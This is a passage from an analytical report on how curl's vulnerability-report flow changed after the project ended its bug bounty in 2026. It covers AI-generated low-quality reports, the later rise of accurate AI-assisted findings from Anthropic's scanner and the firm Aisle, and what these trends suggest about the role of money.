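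If the effect also works in reverse, curl could expect to lose the people it most wanted to keep. But raising rewards at Google differs from abolishing much smaller ones at curl, and some people were already helping curl without pay. By October 2024, reporters had declined the reward for a few of the 73 confirmed vulnerabilities. In January 2026, Stenberg said he believed the best reporters would still come forward.

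In Laszka and colleagues' model, a bounty of zero ends all reporting, good and bad, because money is the reporter's only motive. Real reporters may also want credit for a CVE, a line on their CV, or to help. Stenberg recognised in July that, for this reason, ending rewards might not stop the flood of AI-generated reports.

### How much of the problem is money

The argument for ending rewards depends on money being a main cause of the bad reports, and HackerOne's data cast some doubt on this. At Stenberg's request, the company compared curl with other open source projects that paid bounties. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* reports that over four quarters, curl's report volume rose sharply while the volume at projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Anyone could have used a chatbot to look for vulnerabilities in those projects too, so rewards alone can't explain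 curl's increase. HackerOne's advertising of bounties, which Monnerat complained about, can't explain it either, because the other projects were also on HackerOne.

The comparison covers the number of reports, not their quality, and a group's total can stay flat while one member's count rises. Curl may also have been early to have this problem rather than the only project with it. Node.js soon had it too, and its team wrote that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and became unmanageable over the holidays at the end of 2025.

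Bad reports can also increase at projects that offer no bounty. At FOSDEM in 2026, an audience member told Stenberg that their project had never had a bounty, yet its security reports had increased by 600%. They asked what to do, since they had no bounty to end. This is one person's account of an unnamed project, but it fits Stenberg's belief that many people send slop to help.

Even so, Stenberg suspected that money was "a big part of the explanation", and the best evidence comes from curl itself. In January 2026, other projects were complaining about AI slop in public bug reports and in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, but curl had not seen this. Its bug reports and pull requests were open to the same public and concerned the same famous program as its vulnerability reports, but only the vulnerability reports could earn money, and they were full of junk.

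Stenberg gives a different reason for the lack of AI slop in pull requests. Some 200 automated checks test each one before a person needs to look at it. But ordinary bug reports were also free of slop, and those checks don't apply to them. Even without a bounty, security reports might attract people who want credit for a CVE, which ordinary bug reports don't offer. curl could find out how much difference the money made only by removing it.

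## What happened after curl stopped paying

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026. By then the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers over 100,000 USD. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg asked people to send reports through GitHub instead of HackerOne, partly to make the change obvious. He wanted to remove the incentive for "made up lies", but saw a "non-zero risk" that such reports would keep coming.

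In July 2025, Stenberg expected that ending the rewards would discourage people who submitted random chatbot output, as well as some skilled researchers. He warned that the flood of AI-generated reports might continue anyway.

### To GitHub and back

On 4 February Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that, based on the first few days of reports, "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference". Around the end of the month, in *curl security moves again*, he wrote that the "inflow tsunami has dried out substantially". He wasn't sure that ending the payments was the reason. The move to GitHub might have helped, and the people who sent slop might just need time to find the new place to report.

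Moving the reports to GitHub turned out to be a mistake. GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team, and the team couldn't turn this off, so details of an unfixed flaw could leak. The team also couldn't publish rejected reports, discuss a report without the reporter seeing it, or label reports as AI slop. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and Stenberg wondered whether this would "again open the gates".

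### More reports, and better ones

Many reports came in again, but they were much better. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore", Stenberg wrote on 22 April in *High-Quality Chaos*. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed had recovered to 15–16%. Almost all showed signs of AI use. He could tell from the wording, and from very detailed duplicates that he didn't think people would produce on their own.

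In October, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months and that AI had played some part in every one. He still defined slop the same way, but his experience had changed, and he refused to call these reports slop. In February 2026, he told his FOSDEM audience that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed, though a knowledgeable person still had to judge the results.

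The October post is a reply to people who object to AI and advise Stenberg to ignore reports made with it. He answers that a real vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter how somebody found it. Some curl developers also sell support contracts, which oblige them to deliver secure releases. He praises the new reports for often including a good reproducer, a script or program that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be a hard part of a researcher's job, and now it takes "just a prompt or two". But he still finds the reports far too long and thinks AI models are bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

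### Why accurate reports take more time

The team can close a false report once somebody has shown that the fault doesn't exist, but after confirming a real one they still have much of the work to do. In *The pressure*, written in May 2026, Stenberg says he spent his days verifying claims, judging their importance, writing patches, working out when each bug first appeared, writing detailed advisories, and discussing all this with the researchers and the team. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026) says this takes "hours to days per issue", and longer for higher-quality reports.

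By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Of the first 477 reports under the bounty, 165 described a genuine vulnerability or an ordinary bug, a little over one every two weeks. In 2026 about 15% of reports were vulnerabilities and, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), 43% were ordinary bugs. At seven reports a week, that works out to about four vulnerabilities or bugs for the team to deal with every week, roughly seven times as many as before.

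Halfway through the release cycle in May, the team already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce. Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could in principle ignore the reports but felt responsible for software that runs on nearly every device.

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would take a month off from vulnerability reports, accepting none by form or email from 1 July to 3 August except under paid support contracts. He went ahead even though the CVE programme's rules require organisations that assign their own CVE numbers, as curl does, to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours.

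*What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". One report reached Stenberg's private email address, and he ignored it. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. No emergency came up, but this is weak evidence that a pause is safe, because an attacker who found a flaw in July would have kept quiet about it, and Stenberg admitted that the team couldn't yet know. No company bought a support contract to cover the month. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, but they may have counted on the free service resuming in August.

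The rest didn't reduce the workload for long. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten new reports had arrived each day over the previous weekend and the days after it. The influx persuaded the team to handle lesser flaws in public. Stenberg (2026) had announced the new policy a few days earlier in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. From 26 October, people file low- and medium-severity reports as ordinary public issues on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. As *Scrutinize our assessments* explains, a maintainer labels each public report for assessment, anyone can comment, and the team then rates it low, medium or not a vulnerability.

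Stenberg didn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share it. He also wanted more people to review the fixes before a release. Researchers had begun to run each newly published fix through their AI tools to look for similar mistakes nearby. However, attackers can read about a flaw weeks before users get the corrected version. Stenberg accepts this risk for flaws that are "not terrible".

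Stenberg would have preferred to drop the least serious reports. Many describe strange combinations of curl's options that no real application would use. But if the curl team refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one. The team can still be stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

The new policy seems to have helped a little. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 21 November that curl had received eight reports in the previous week and confirmed none. Rejected reports were now easy to turn into ordinary bugs because they were already in the public tracker, and newcomers were sending fixes for some of them.

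### Anthropic's 45 findings

In late October the project signed up for OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open source programs for vulnerabilities. It had good reason to join, since Anthropic had recently reported a high-severity flaw in curl (Stenberg's weekly email, 14 November 2026). The project had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), and it brought a release forward to 14 October to fix this one.

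The scanner's first email arrived on 5 November and listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 on GitHub over several days so his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

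The table compares these results with earlier reports. The last row for 2026 is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and the confirmed rate for that year is the figure Stenberg gave in April.

| Verdict | First 477 reports (2019–2024) | 2026, before the scan | Anthropic's 45 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 15% | about 15–16% | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | about 43% | 80% |
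| Neither | 65% | about 41% | 9% |

The scan had a lower confirmed rate than the average reporter under the old bounty, but 41 of its 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, compared with only about a third of the old reports. The confirmed rate was a fair measure of wasted time in 2025, when most failed reports contained nothing useful. It is a much weaker measure for reports like the scan's. The rate also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg writes that the project had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity one.

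The middle column gives some reason to doubt that slop has gone. If Stenberg's percentages are right, about two in five reports in 2026 still described no fault that the team accepted, so "accurate" describes the typical report better than it describes all of them. Some of those two in five may be duplicates, though, and an honest misreading of the code is not slop.

Even useful findings took time to handle. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later, and most of the proposed patches needed human work. Stenberg pointed out that no user had ever run into these problems, and he was prepared to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. In his weekly email of 5 December 2026, he mentioned another 25 findings from the same scanner, all of low severity. The team put them aside until after the release planned for 9 December.

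### What caused the change

Ending the rewards can't explain the rise in accurate reports, and if anything should have reduced their number. The platform can't explain it either, because curl was back on HackerOne when the better reports came in.

Better AI tools are the obvious possible explanation, and other projects noticed the same shift. In April Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others saw it too, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Django, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called this an "unscientific poll", and maintainers with nothing to report had little reason to answer. But curl's own experience also suggests that the tools improved. In May Stenberg wrote that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found a single low-severity flaw in its first scan of curl, and by the autumn Anthropic had found the high-severity one.

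Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Copilot or Culprit?*, a study of 120,918 public bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026. They drew 100 projects at random from popular GitHub repositories with a moderate number of issues and added the Linux kernel. Two language models each classified every report and the maintainers' replies, and three people settled the disagreements. A report counted as AI-involved if an AI had found the bug or helped a person find it, or if a maintainer suspected that an AI had written the report.

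The share of public bug reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the valid share grew by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. Public bug reports rarely earn anyone money, so the end of a bounty can't have caused this improvement. It supports the view that the tools, or the people using them, got better.

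The improvement has limits. Liu and colleagues found that AI-involved reports were no more or less likely to be valid than other reports from the same project and quarter. The share of reports without a clear verdict also grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so the rising validity applies to a shrinking part of the reports. Of 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that were closed within 90 days, 71 had received no comment. Many projects apparently ignore such reports, which Stenberg says curl cannot do.

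The study is also an imperfect match for curl because it covers public reports of all kinds of bugs, while curl's flood of reports came through a private channel for vulnerabilities. It can only detect AI use that somebody admitted or suspected. Stenberg sees AI in every report he gets, so the study's 8.3% figure is probably far too low, and the comparison group may include many AI-assisted reports.

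It is still unclear why the bad reports disappeared. Better tools that no longer invented nonexistent functions could be the whole explanation, but Google's experience in the same year suggests that money still mattered. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open source products, for which it had been paying rewards. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid. The company had already complained in March about invented and trivial bugs. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, describes Google's reviewers as overwhelmed.

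In the autumn of 2026, when everyone had access to the same AI models, Google's paid programme was overwhelmed by invalid reports, while curl, which didn't pay, received few invented ones, as Stenberg's theory about money predicts. But the two organisations are very different, and Google may count as invalid some reports that curl would file as ordinary bugs.

Another part of the argument that money drove the slop has weakened. In January 2026, AI-generated junk reached curl only through the one channel that paid. By October, AI-aided pull requests, some of them poor, were rising steeply, and Stenberg limited each contributor to two open ones at a time. In November, people were also reporting ordinary bugs that their AI tools had found. Nobody was paying for these pull requests or bug reports. Most plausibly, better tools produced the flood of accurate reports, and ending the rewards removed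 some of the slop. Nobody can say how much it removed, because everything changed within about two months.

### Finding flaws without a reward

Stenberg's fear of losing skilled researchers looks unfounded, judging by the number of flaws. In his weekly email of 18 September 2026, he counted 45 CVEs published that year. According to his email of 16 October, another 24 were published with the 14 October release and 19 more were waiting for the December release, which would bring the year's total to 88. The project's own list, *CVEs*, had 215 entries in early September, so curl had published about 170 in all the years before 2026.

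Much of this is the work of Aisle, a security firm. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that the firm had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl by October, more than any other group or individual. He has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with it. Aisle also helps with repairs, something he had found lacking in the reporters of 2025. In September it sent a separate list of 160 ordinary bugs, many with patches, and one of its employees, Joshua Rogers, was the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 25 September 2026.

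Aisle has a commercial reason to look for flaws in curl without a bounty. Finding them in a famous and heavily tested program is good advertising for its AI tools, and the company promptly blogged that 18 of its CVEs were part of the October release. In total, curl published 24 that day. This works for curl as long as the publicity is worth the effort to Aisle, and a less famous project may never attract such a firm.

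The total is still high without Aisle. Its 35 findings don't all belong to 2026, so others found at least 34 of the 69 CVEs published that year by mid-October. The team had confirmed only 12 reports in all of 2025. It is unclear from these totals whether Harry Sintonen and the other successful hunters kept looking for flaws without pay, or whether people with AI tools took their place.

The new flaws are also mostly minor. Of the nine that curl lists for 2 September, eight have the lowest severity. The bounty paid about 500 USD for such a flaw, and people now report them for free, faster than the team can comfortably handle. Curl might not have been able to keep paying rewards anyway, since the Internet Bug Bounty later stopped accepting new reports, as SecurityWeek also notes.
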